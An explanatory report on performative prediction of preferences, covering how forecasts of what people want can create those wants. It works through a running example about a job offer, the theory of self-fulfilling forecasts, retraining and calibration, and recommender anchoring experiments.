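# Performative prediction of preferences: when forecasting what someone wants changes what they want

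## What it means for a forecast of someone's wishes to change them

Performative prediction is prediction that affects the outcome it is about. People can hear a forecast about themselves and respond to it, whereas a comet's orbit stays the same whatever astronomers publish. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described. Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field. One example in the survey is a video site that displays a clip prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

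In this report, a *forecast* is a statement of what a person wants or would want, often given as a probability, and the *predictor* is the system that makes it. For example, recommender systems forecast which film someone will enjoy, and medical ethicists have debated software that would estimate which treatment an unconscious patient would choose.

Suppose Ana has been offered a job abroad and can't decide whether to take it. She asks an AI assistant with access to years of her messages whether she would want the job after thinking it over carefully. It answers "very likely". Ana thinks about the job all weekend with that reply in mind, and by Monday she wants to go. A week later, the company that runs the assistant asks her whether she wants the job. She says yes, and the company scores the forecast as correct.

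Perhaps the forecast was correct and Ana would have said yes anyway, in which case her messages may have contained signs of it. Or she may have been evenly torn until two words decided it. The company's records look the same either way. The two cases differ in her *baseline preference*, which is what she would want if nobody had shown her a forecast or acted on one. Nobody can observe that directly once she has read the reply.

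Ana's baseline is what she would have come to want without the forecast. She need not have had a finished ranking of her options beforehand. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review several decades of psychology and economics and conclude that people form and revise their preferences through acting, using tools and dealing with others. They note, for instance, that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain at first. Without the forecast, other things would still have shaped Ana's wish, such as a call to her sister or a bad day at the office.

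### Four things a forecast could be about

"What Ana would want" is ambiguous, and the readings differ in whether anyone can ever check them.

Ana's *present choice* is what she would do if she had to answer today. An employer could observe it by demanding an answer. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop mental states from economics, though economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Choices are an imperfect guide to wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer who sees only behaviour cannot work out both what a person prefers and how rational she is without making normative assumptions. Ana might turn the job down this afternoon because she doesn't want it or because she is panicking.

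Ana's *future preference* is what she will want at some later date, such as next spring, whether or not she has reflected on it by then. We can observe it by waiting until that date. Ana may forecast it badly, because people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. Economists call this projection bias, and *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalisation as tastes change, treats it as something to test for in people's forecasts of their own ratings.

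Her *considered preference* is what she wants after actually thinking the matter over, and the company can observe it by asking her when she has finished.

Ana's *idealised preference* is what she would want under better conditions. Franklin and colleagues list the usual ones: rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. Nobody can observe this preference, because she will never fully meet those conditions. For example, she can't have full information about a life she hasn't lived. Philosophers also dispute which conditions belong on the list.

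The phrase "after careful thought" fits both the considered and the idealised preference, so it is easy to test a forecast of the first and advertise it as a forecast of the second. Ana's answer to the company is evidence about her considered preference. If the company then claims that its assistant knows what people *really* want, it cannot check that claim with its data.

Even when preferences can be observed, asking about them influences them to some degree. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Similarly, a follow-up question that begins "Are you still keen on..." will not measure quite the same thing as a neutral one.

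### How a forecast reaches the person

The simplest way for a forecast to change Ana's wishes is for someone to show it to her, though it has no effect unless she gives it some credit. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, argues that every self-fulfilling prediction starts with somebody treating it as credible and then relying on it. Their reasons may have little to do with evidence. They may trust the prediction because its source has an impressive reputation, because they like what it says, or because it is the only one available. Ana could believe the assistant because it has been right about her before, or because "very likely" makes her sound adventurous.

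Using such a forecast to make up one's mind is odd. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a tension between two attractive ideas. The first is that a person should treat a choice as hers to make, so that the only question is which option is right. The second is that people who know they procrastinate or fall into low moods have to plan around those facts, which requires predicting their own behavior and moods. If Ana knows she gets homesick every winter, she would be foolish to ignore it. But relying on a forecast that she will want the job is stranger, because whether she wants it is what she is trying to settle. If she reasons "I would want it, so I suppose I do", the forecast becomes one of her reasons for wanting the job, and her wanting it later confirms the forecast.

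A forecast can also change what a person wants without her ever seeing it, if someone else acts on it. The best-known demonstration of this kind of effect concerns ability rather than wishes. In an experiment described in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave teachers at an elementary school the names of about a fifth of their pupils and said a test had predicted unusual intellectual gains for these children that year. The researchers had actually picked the names at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than their classmates, and the proposed explanation is that the teachers had treated them differently. Ana's assistant could affect her wishes in a similar way if it never displayed "very likely" and used the estimate only to arrange what she sees. It might move flats in the foreign city up her feed, drop local vacancies from it, and put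 a draft reply to the recruiter in her outbox. As she became more familiar with life abroad and lost touch with her options at home, her preference could shift toward moving.

In the remaining route, the company adds Ana's yes to the data it uses to train the next version of the predictor. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call this an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision based on a model affects an outcome that is later used to train the model. The next forecast for Ana, or for someone like her, then draws on a wish that an earlier forecast helped create. Retraining affects people only when the company shows someone the new forecast or acts on it.

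*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a policy proposal, treats it as nearly inevitable that a system that learns someone's preferences will change them. In its account, the system adapts how it treats her, which influences her behaviour and, in turn, her preferences. Each step is plausible, but learning preferences doesn't always change them. A predictor that stored an accurate profile of Ana and did nothing with it would leave her as she was. How strong these effects are in practice is an empirical question.

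### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", illustrates it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the week the withdrawals have made the rumour true. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs open to them except strikebreaking. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

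A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if making it causes it to come true, and *self-negating* if making it causes it to fail. In the standard example of self-negation, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, but farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never happens. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes this example from the philosopher Roger Buck. Similarly, Ana might resent the idea that software can predict what she wants, and stay home to prove it wrong.

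Merton required the original belief to be false, a condition that is hard to apply to wishes. Ana had no settled view on Friday, so it is hard to call "she will want the job" false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, instead allows the belief to be arbitrary and asks what would have happened under a different one. If Ana would have decided to stay had the reply been "very unlikely", the forecast was self-fulfilling, regardless of what she wanted on Friday, if anything. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause for evidence. Ana and the company both meet this condition if they conclude that the assistant detected a wish it had in fact helped to produce.

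A forecast of someone's wishes can cause a result that would have come about anyway. The reply may have persuaded Ana on Saturday, although her sister would have talked her into going on Sunday. Also, "very likely" states a probability, which a single yes cannot make strictly true. A weaker definition by Matthew Kopec, which Harel notes, suits such forecasts better because it requires only that publishing the prediction changes the chance of the predicted event.

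### A changed report, a changed choice, a changed preference

When Ana says yes to the company, at least three different things may have changed.

The forecast may have changed only what she says she wants, while her wish is the same as it was on Friday. She might agree because disagreeing would mean explaining herself, or because she remembers the reply and wants to seem consistent. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives a parallel example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and therefore marks an ordinary essay generously. The generous mark makes the prediction come true without any improvement in the pupil's writing.

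A forecast may change what someone chooses without changing what she wants, because her options have changed or because she reasons about them differently. Naito and Shirado (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. In one of their experiments, 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held a dollar. Box B held three dollars if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. In fact, the researchers had fixed the prediction in advance, always "both" for one group and always "only B" for the other. Players learned the prediction after each round. The predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because players in the "both" group increasingly took both boxes.

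For the "both" group, Box B was always empty, so taking both boxes paid a dollar and taking B alone paid nothing. Those payoffs could produce what looks like a predictor getting to know its subjects, without anyone acquiring a new desire. The players presumably wanted more money in round five, just as they had in round one. Similarly, Ana might accept the job because her current employer heard about the forecast and gave her projects to somebody else.

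Or Ana's preference itself may have changed, which Franklin and colleagues would describe as a change in the mental processes that make her like or dislike something. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warns that a system could change what people prefer without immediately affecting what they do, and so escape rules that mention only behaviour. For example, Ana might have come to want the job but still turn it down for her mother's sake.

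Telling a changed preference from a changed report takes more than one question. If she still says yes months later, when someone else asks in different words and her old projects are options again, a changed preference becomes the better explanation. Many studies only collect a rating minutes after the forecast. That rating records what people say they want, which may differ from what they want.

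### What Ana's agreement proves

Merton saw that a prophet whose prophecy has fulfilled itself will cite events as proof that he was right all along. Self-fulfilling forecasts also make bad predictors hard to catch, because the usual check is to compare forecasts with what happens. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* imagines two police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, which a software bug has made essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look good at the end of the month. The other rotates different officers through the hotspots without changing how heavily they are patrolled, and soon finds that the forecasts are useless. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, describe a case in which a court jails a defendant whom software has rated high-risk,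 and prison itself is the main cause of the later crimes, so the rating is correct for the wrong reasons.

Ana's yes supports the forecast only to the extent that she would have been less likely to say yes if the forecast had been wrong about what she wanted before seeing it. Her agreement is no evidence if she would have come round to whatever the assistant displayed, but it is nearly as strong as it seems if she is hard to sway. A match is therefore some evidence, but weak, and its strength depends on how easily forecasts sway people. Biggs's remedy is a comparison group that sees no forecast, like the untreated groups medicine uses to measure placebo effects. Withholding the forecast from some people at random would show how much forecasts sway people on average, though not how much this one swayed Ana.

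The change in Ana isn't necessarily bad, because people can be wrong about their own future wants and other people's experience can help. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to future events. It also cites a 2009 study in which participants predicted their enjoyment of an event more accurately from another person's reaction alone than from information about the event itself, though they believed the opposite. If the assistant had added that most people who moved for reasons like Ana's were glad of it a year later, she would have had a good reason to reconsider. But she shouldn't defer completely. In the paper's own test, members of a film service predicted how they would rate a particular film they hadn't seen more accurately than the service's recommender and three others trained for the comparison did.

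Deliberate influence on preferences is not objectionable in itself either. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education and public anti-smoking campaigns. *Legitimate preference change* is, roughly, change that the person can direct, understand and reverse, although theories differ on the exact test. Whether Ana's change was legitimate depends largely on whether her preference would have shifted as much had the assistant displayed "very likely" at random. If the reply came with reasons, and she checked them against what she knows of herself, a groundless forecast would probably have influenced her less. If the appearance of certainty was enough to persuade her, a groundless forecast would have worked just as well, and she learned nothing about herself from this one, even if she turns out to be happy abroad.

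## The mathematics of forecasts that affect their own target

Morgenstern warned in 1928 that people would react to an economist's forecast. The economist could allow for their reaction and publish a corrected figure, but they would react to that figure too, and it isn't obvious that the corrections ever end.

Two papers from 1954 argued that a public prediction can come true even when it affects the outcome it predicts. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll that puts one candidate ahead can win her extra votes or send voters to her rival. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no influence on events. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of the argument, at least one public prediction will come true whenever the outcome depends continuously on the prediction,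 meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Let f(p) be the share of people who want something after seeing a forecast that a share p of them will. Because f(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. That p is a *fixed point*, a forecast that equals the outcome that follows it. A fixed point exists even if people tend to do the opposite of what they hear. For example, if f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.18 and a forecast of 0.1 leads to 0.82, but a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.5.

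Knowing that a fixed point exists doesn't help much if nobody knows f. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers gave no efficient way to find one. Later economists disagreed about how widely the result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a market economy under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative in principle.

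A further problem for preferences is that the equation f(p) = p compares the forecast with what people want after seeing it and leaves out what they would have wanted without seeing it.

### Stable predictors and optimal ones

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020), which founded the machine learning field of the same name, replaces the single published figure with a model that makes a separate forecast for each person. Its main device, the *distribution map* D(θ), gives the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from using model θ. Textbook machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every model.

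A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one person's characteristics and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the forecast was. The model appears twice on the right-hand side, so there are two ways to lower the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning, or fitting the model to people as they currently are, and the second steering, or changing people so that they are easier to predict.

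A predictor is *performatively stable* if no alternative beats it on the data it has produced. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each predictor is judged on the data that predictor would produce. A company can check stability by training a new model on its own records and seeing whether it does better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to certify, because the company would have to know how people would have responded to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point give no reason to change the model.

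Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to distinguish the two ideas. The coin has a visible feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and its chance of landing heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ measures the feature's direct effect on that chance, and ε measures how strongly the model's parameter θ influences it. The model forecasts the chance as 1/2 + θX.

If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a model trained on coins that no forecast has influenced has θ = 0.1 and forecasts a 60% chance of heads for coins with X = +1. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125. It forecasts 62.5% for those coins, and 62.5% of them land heads. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. It forecasts about 66.7%, but only 63.3% land heads. The model with the lowest error is therefore systematically wrong about the frequency of heads. Its forecasts are too extreme because a more extreme forecast pushes the coin further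 from 50%, which makes the coin easier to predict.

When models influence people only weakly, stable and optimal models lie close together, and Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them. They also study what happens when a company keeps retraining, fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced. Whether this converges depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If ε is not below γ/β, or if the loss lacks the curvature or smoothness that γ and β describe, retraining may never converge.

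With squared error and a single number to forecast, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that raising the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point.

### A hundred people like Ana

The following numbers are invented. Of 100 people with an offer like Ana's, 40 would say yes to the job if nobody showed them a forecast. The assistant shows all of them the same forecast p. The *response strength*, written s, is the share of the distance from baseline to forecast that people move when they see the forecast. The share who say yes is then

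f(p) = (1 − s) · 0.4 + s · p

With s = 0.8, which is a strong response, this becomes f(p) = 0.08 + 0.8p.

Suppose the assistant forecasts 0.9, which is 50 points above the baseline of 0.4. Eighty people say yes, so the company compares 90 with 80 and records an error of 10 points. In general, the measured error is the true error multiplied by 1 − s, which here is one fifth. Similarly, a forecast of 0.1 is 30 points too low, but it brings the share down to 0.16 and so appears to be wrong by only 6 points. A company that knew s could divide the measured error by 1 − s to recover the true error, but measuring s takes more than a list of forecasts and answers from a single round.

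Next, the company retrains. What follows depends on whether the first forecast left a mark.

| Round | Forecast if the effect fades | Say yes | Would say yes untold | Forecast if the change lasts | Say yes | Would say yes untold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 72 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 72 | 65.6 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 60.5 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

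If the effect fades between rounds, or if each round involves new people, the baseline is 0.40 every time. The company trains on an outcome of 0.80 and forecasts 0.80, which yields an outcome of 0.72. The next forecast, 0.72, yields 0.656, and outcomes keep falling toward 0.40. This is the convergence that Perdomo and colleagues describe, with a sensitivity of 0.8, and here the only stable forecast is the true baseline.

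The forecast returns slowly, though, taking 18 rounds of retraining to come within 0.01 of 0.4. If each round involves 100 new people, about 200 people in total say yes who would otherwise have said no. Some of them will have moved abroad, and more accurate forecasts in later rounds won't undo those moves.

The return to exactly 0.4 also depends on the formula's assumption that a forecast only pulls people toward itself. Suppose that seeing any forecast also gets people thinking about life abroad and adds five points to the share who say yes. Then f(p) = 0.13 + 0.8p, and retraining settles at 0.65. The extra five points grow to 25 because each retraining raises the next forecast, which in turn raises the share who say yes. Forecasts of 0.65 would keep coming true, although the share would be 0.4 if people saw no forecast.

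Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this kind of response in general. In his model, the average outcome is a stable part, which the forecast cannot change, plus the forecast multiplied by a feedback coefficient. His example is the time people spend watching a video, where the stable part might reflect the video's quality. With a coefficient between 0 and 1, retraining converges to the stable part divided by one minus the coefficient. Hardt proves that when the coefficient is larger, a suitable penalty on large forecasts still makes retraining converge. The resulting forecasts are proportional to the stable part, so a video with twice the stable part of another gets twice the forecast.

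That is reassuring for a platform that only needs to rank videos, provided all of them have the same coefficient. Hardt also covers the case where the coefficients differ, which can distort the proportions. If two groups' answers both have a stable part of 0.1, but the coefficient is 0.5 in one group and 0.8 in the other, retraining settles at 0.2 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, which looks keener because it is more suggestible.

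### When the change lasts

On the right-hand side of the table, the people who came to want the job after the first forecast still want it when the company asks again. The new baseline is 80, and the second forecast is 0.8. Since f is now 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.8, the forecast is exactly right. It stays right in every later round, and those rounds contain no evidence that the baseline was originally 40.

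The end point depends entirely on the company's first forecast. If that forecast had been 0.5, the result would have settled permanently at 48, and if it had been 0.1, at 16. In each case, only the first forecast would have been inaccurate.

Perdomo and colleagues leave this out, because their distribution map has people respond to each model as if it were the first. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response depend on the current state of the population as well as on the model. In one of its examples, the new population is a weighted mix of the previous population and the response to the latest model. Ana's lasting case has this form, with a weight of 0.2 on what people wanted before and 0.8 on the forecast. For squared error, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the sensitivity to both the population and the model is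 below one half. The lasting case has a sensitivity of 0.8, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Retraining still converges, but it can settle on any forecast between 0 and 1.

Brown and colleagues also consider a method in which the company keeps the same model in use until people's responses stop changing, and only then retrains. This is sensible if people are slow to hear about a new model, but in the lasting case it would be worse than retraining at once. If a hundred people saw 0.9 repeatedly, the count would go from 80 to 88 to 89.6 and finally to 90, and the company would conclude that its first forecast had been right all along.

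Real preferences probably fall between the two sides of the table. If the baseline for each round sits halfway between 40 and the latest share, the excess over 40 shrinks by a tenth each round instead of a fifth. Preferences can also change because of events outside the company's control. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that drift for such reasons while also responding to the model. A fall from 80 to 72 could mean that the forecast's effect is fading or that rents have gone up in the foreign city.

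Hardt shows that a company can calculate the feedback coefficient from three successive forecasts if the response never changes. In the fading case, the forecasts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.72. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so the coefficient is 0.8. Hardt also shows that this calculation fails when the stable part or the coefficient varies over time, unless the company knows something about how they vary. In the lasting case, for example, the forecasts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so the calculation gives a coefficient of zero and the company would infer that its forecasts have no influence. The records would be the same if the share of people who wanted the job had always been 80% and everyone had ignored the assistant.

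### Two forecasts that both come true

Many systems act on a forecast only when it passes a cut-off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant fills people's feeds with flats and jobs abroad when its estimate is 0.5 or higher, and shows them only local ones when it is lower. Suppose that, as a result, 10 out of 100 people say yes when the estimate is below 0.5, and 90 out of 100 say yes when it is 0.5 or higher.

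Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both come true in this population, and retraining reaches one or the other in a single step. If the company's first estimate is 0.49, 10 people will end up wanting to go, and if it is 0.50, 90 will. Both forecasts are stable, but neither has to be close to what people would have wanted if the assistant had left their feeds alone. If 40 people would have wanted to go in that case, one forecast is 30 points below that number and the other is 50 points above it. The company can't use accuracy to choose between the forecasts, because both are perfectly accurate.

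Kehrenberg and colleagues note that there can be more than one stable point in general, and even without a cut-off, a smooth S-shaped response can equal the forecast at several places. But cut-offs are common. Public schools in Wisconsin offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe evidence that the likelihood of graduating jumps at that threshold.

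A jump in the other direction can leave no stable forecast. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A hospital can create something similar on purpose. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate whether a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the forecast fails, as the hospital intends.

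Even when a stable model exists, it can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the influence is even slightly above the convergence threshold, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no efficient method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the company choose at random among several models. They consider any "no-regret" updating method, meaning one whose long-run average loss is about as low as that of the best single model picked in hindsight on the same data. Standard forms of gradient descent have this property. A random mixture of the models produced by such a method is approximately stable, however people respond. A similar result holds if people react to the whole history of past models. In the alternating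 example, the forecasts would stay just above or below one half, the outcome would be 1 about half the time, and no fixed forecast would have done better on the same outcomes.

So a company can nearly always reach a point where its own data give it no reason to change its predictor. Farina and Perdomo add that this outcome may be bad, since in some cases the stable solution has the highest performative risk.

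### What calibration can't show

The usual test of a probability forecast is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if 70% of the people who receive a forecast of 70% say yes, and the same holds for every other probability it forecasts. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds within each of many groups, such as women under 30 or people who have lived abroad before.

Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that there is an efficient way to find multicalibrated forecasts, however people respond to them. The response may change abruptly as the forecast changes, and the predictor doesn't need to know anything about it beforehand. The result has two main conditions. The predictor must be allowed to randomise, and forecasts may change only people's outcomes, not the characteristics that the forecasts are based on.

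Perdomo uses a method from Vladimir Vovk and colleagues that shows how this is possible. Before each new forecast, the method adds up its past errors, giving more weight to similar people who received similar forecasts. If outcomes were higher than forecast even near the top of the scale, it forecasts 1. If they were lower even near the bottom, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it picks a forecast at which the past errors cancel. This works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also works when people are suggestible or stubborn. The final predictor uses the forecasting rule from a past round chosen at random. The guaranteed limit on its calibration error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, which is about as fast as in problems where forecasts have no influence.

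Perdomo shows that such a predictor may achieve little, even though it seems to answer Morgenstern. In his counterexample, people have no distinguishing characteristics and the outcome follows the forecast almost exactly. If the forecast is p, the share who say yes is p + 0.01 when p is at most one half and p − 0.01 when it is higher, so no single forecast comes true. But if a predictor switches at random between one half and a number slightly above it, the share is 51% after the first forecast and about 49% after the second, and the errors average out. Its calibration error can be made arbitrarily small.

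That predictor gives everybody practically the same forecast, so it explains none of the variation in what they want. Its average squared error is about 1/4, the worst that any forecast could achieve in this population. Forecasting 0 for everyone would bring the error down to 0.01, because only 1% of people would then say yes, and forecasting 1 would do equally well. Neither would be any better at finding out what people want. They score well because they push nearly everyone to the same answer. (The same thing happens among the hundred people like Ana, where a forecast of 0 has a lower expected squared error than the true baseline of 0.4.)

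*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) points out that a calibrated forecast can also fail to give users a useful set of answers. Users often want a set that contains the right answer with, say, 90% probability, but a calibrated forecast of one half can offer only the set "yes or no", which is certain to be right and of no use. The paper also finds that the amount of data needed for useful sets grows roughly with 1/(1 − L)², where L is the strength of the forecasts' influence. An influence of 0.8 would therefore require about 25 times as much data as a population that ignores forecasts, and at 1 or above no method can guarantee useful sets.

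A more thorough audit of the same records won't show whether a predictor caused the answers it forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo uses the fact that a predictor is multicalibrated exactly when it passes a collection of tests. Each test uses people's characteristics, forecasts and answers to try to distinguish the real answers from ones generated at random using the forecast probabilities. A predictor can pass all of these tests while causing the answers it forecasts. Perdomo writes that someone looking only at the data might conclude that "It's just a great predictor."

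Testing on more of the same users can also mislead. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study models that influence the people in the sample, the wider population or both. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. For example, a company's existing customers might reliably come to want what its assistant forecasts, while the wider public is irritated by the forecasts and comes to want something else.

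Calibration therefore cannot show that a predictor found a preference rather than created it. It would be good evidence in one special case, the fading version of Ana's example, where the only calibrated forecast is the true baseline. But a company could rely on this only if it already knew that its forecasts shift people's preferences toward what was forecast, have no other effect, and stop influencing people before the next round. To know that, it would have to find out what people want when no forecast has reached them.

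## What happens when people are shown a forecast of their preferences

An experimenter can separate the effect of a forecast from what people already wanted by making up forecasts and assigning them at random. Suppose half of a group reads that they will love a film, and the other half reads that they will dislike it. If the first half rates it higher, the forecasts probably caused the difference. Researchers have run experiments like this since the early 2000s, mostly with films, television and jokes. Their results give rough estimates of the response strength s, usually between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with 0.8 in the invented example about Ana.

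### Films beside an altered prediction

In one experiment in *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003), users of the film site MovieLens re-rated films they had already rated. They saw a "predicted" rating beside some of the films that was one point above or below their earlier rating. Without a prediction, people were fairly consistent. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, the consistency of repeated ratings was about 60%, and higher when people saw an accurate prediction. When the prediction was wrong, people tended to shift their ratings toward it. Some changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations report's *Good ratings gone bad*.

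A second experiment used films that people had not rated before. One group saw only accurate predictions, while others saw predictions that were too high or too low, and people tended to shift their ratings toward the prediction they saw. Even a shift toward an accurate prediction makes a recommender look better than it would if people rated films without seeing its predictions.

People in the re-rating experiment had seen the films long before, so a prediction could not change how much they had enjoyed them at the time. Someone who gives a film three stars one year and four the next may remember it only vaguely, and so be open to suggestion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forecasts change what people report, but weak evidence that they change preferences. To study a preference while it forms, researchers have to give people something new.

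### How far a displayed rating pulls

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people forecasts of their preferences in three laboratory experiments. The figures here come from an earlier workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five. A control group saw no forecast and gave it 3.22 on average. Other participants read that a recommender system had predicted they would rate the episode 4.5, or 1.5, but the researchers had invented both numbers. Among people who read a forecast before watching, the average rating was 3.48 after the high forecast and 2.78 after the low one. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect by convention.

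The second experiment used real forecasts from a recommender, which estimated how 197 people would rate a show they hadn't seen, based on their ratings of other shows. The researchers raised the estimate by 1.5 points for some people and lowered it by 1.5 for others. Relative to the original estimate, people who saw a raised forecast rated their show 0.52 points higher than people who saw a lowered one. An unaltered forecast made no detectable difference to the average rating. This is consistent with ratings simply moving toward the forecast, because forecasts that are right on average wouldn't change the average rating.

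In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then 40 more with a predicted rating beside each one. The researchers had shifted 30 of these predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On average, people's ratings moved by 0.35 points for each point of shift. The relationship was linear, so within that range people did not discount less accurate predictions more heavily.

Dividing each gap by the distance between the two forecasts gives an estimate of s.

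| What people rated | Forecasts compared | Gap in average rating | Response strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, forecast before watching | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, forecast after watching | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, tentative forecast before watching | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Television shows, real forecast altered | 1.5 above and below | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real forecast altered | 1.5 above and below | 1.06 | 0.35 |

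These values are well below 0.8. In the fading version of Ana's example, lowering s from 0.8 to 0.35 would cut the retraining needed to get close to the true baseline from 18 rounds to four. But a joke rating is much less important than a wish to move abroad, and s may not be similar for both.

The joke experiment also suggests that s can overstate how much more accurate a predictor looks when its forecasts are shown. If everyone moved 35% of the way to the forecast, the typical forecasting error would be 35% smaller when people saw an unaltered forecast than when they saw none. It was less than 10% smaller. The comparison is rough, because only some participants rated jokes without a forecast, and those jokes always came last. A likely reason for the gap is that ratings contain a good deal of random variation that a forecast doesn't remove, so showing a forecast can noticeably shift a group's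 average without making each person much easier to predict.

### Credibility and display

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, even a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates of unrelated quantities. If forecasts of preferences worked the same way, they would influence people whether or not they trusted the system.

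To test this, Adomavicius and colleagues told some of the sitcom viewers that the recommender was at an early stage of development and its forecast was tentative. The gap in ratings between viewers shown high and low forecasts then fell from 0.70 to 0.25 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and so is not purely numerical. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Each group had only about 30 people, and on the workshop paper's figures the difference between the two gaps is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

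The same researchers later tried to reduce the forecast's effect on ratings by changing how it was displayed. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), people rated jokes beside predictions that were accurate, one star too high or one star too low. Each person saw the predictions in one of seven formats. For jokes shown without a prediction, the recommender's average forecast was within a hundredth of a star of the average baseline rating.

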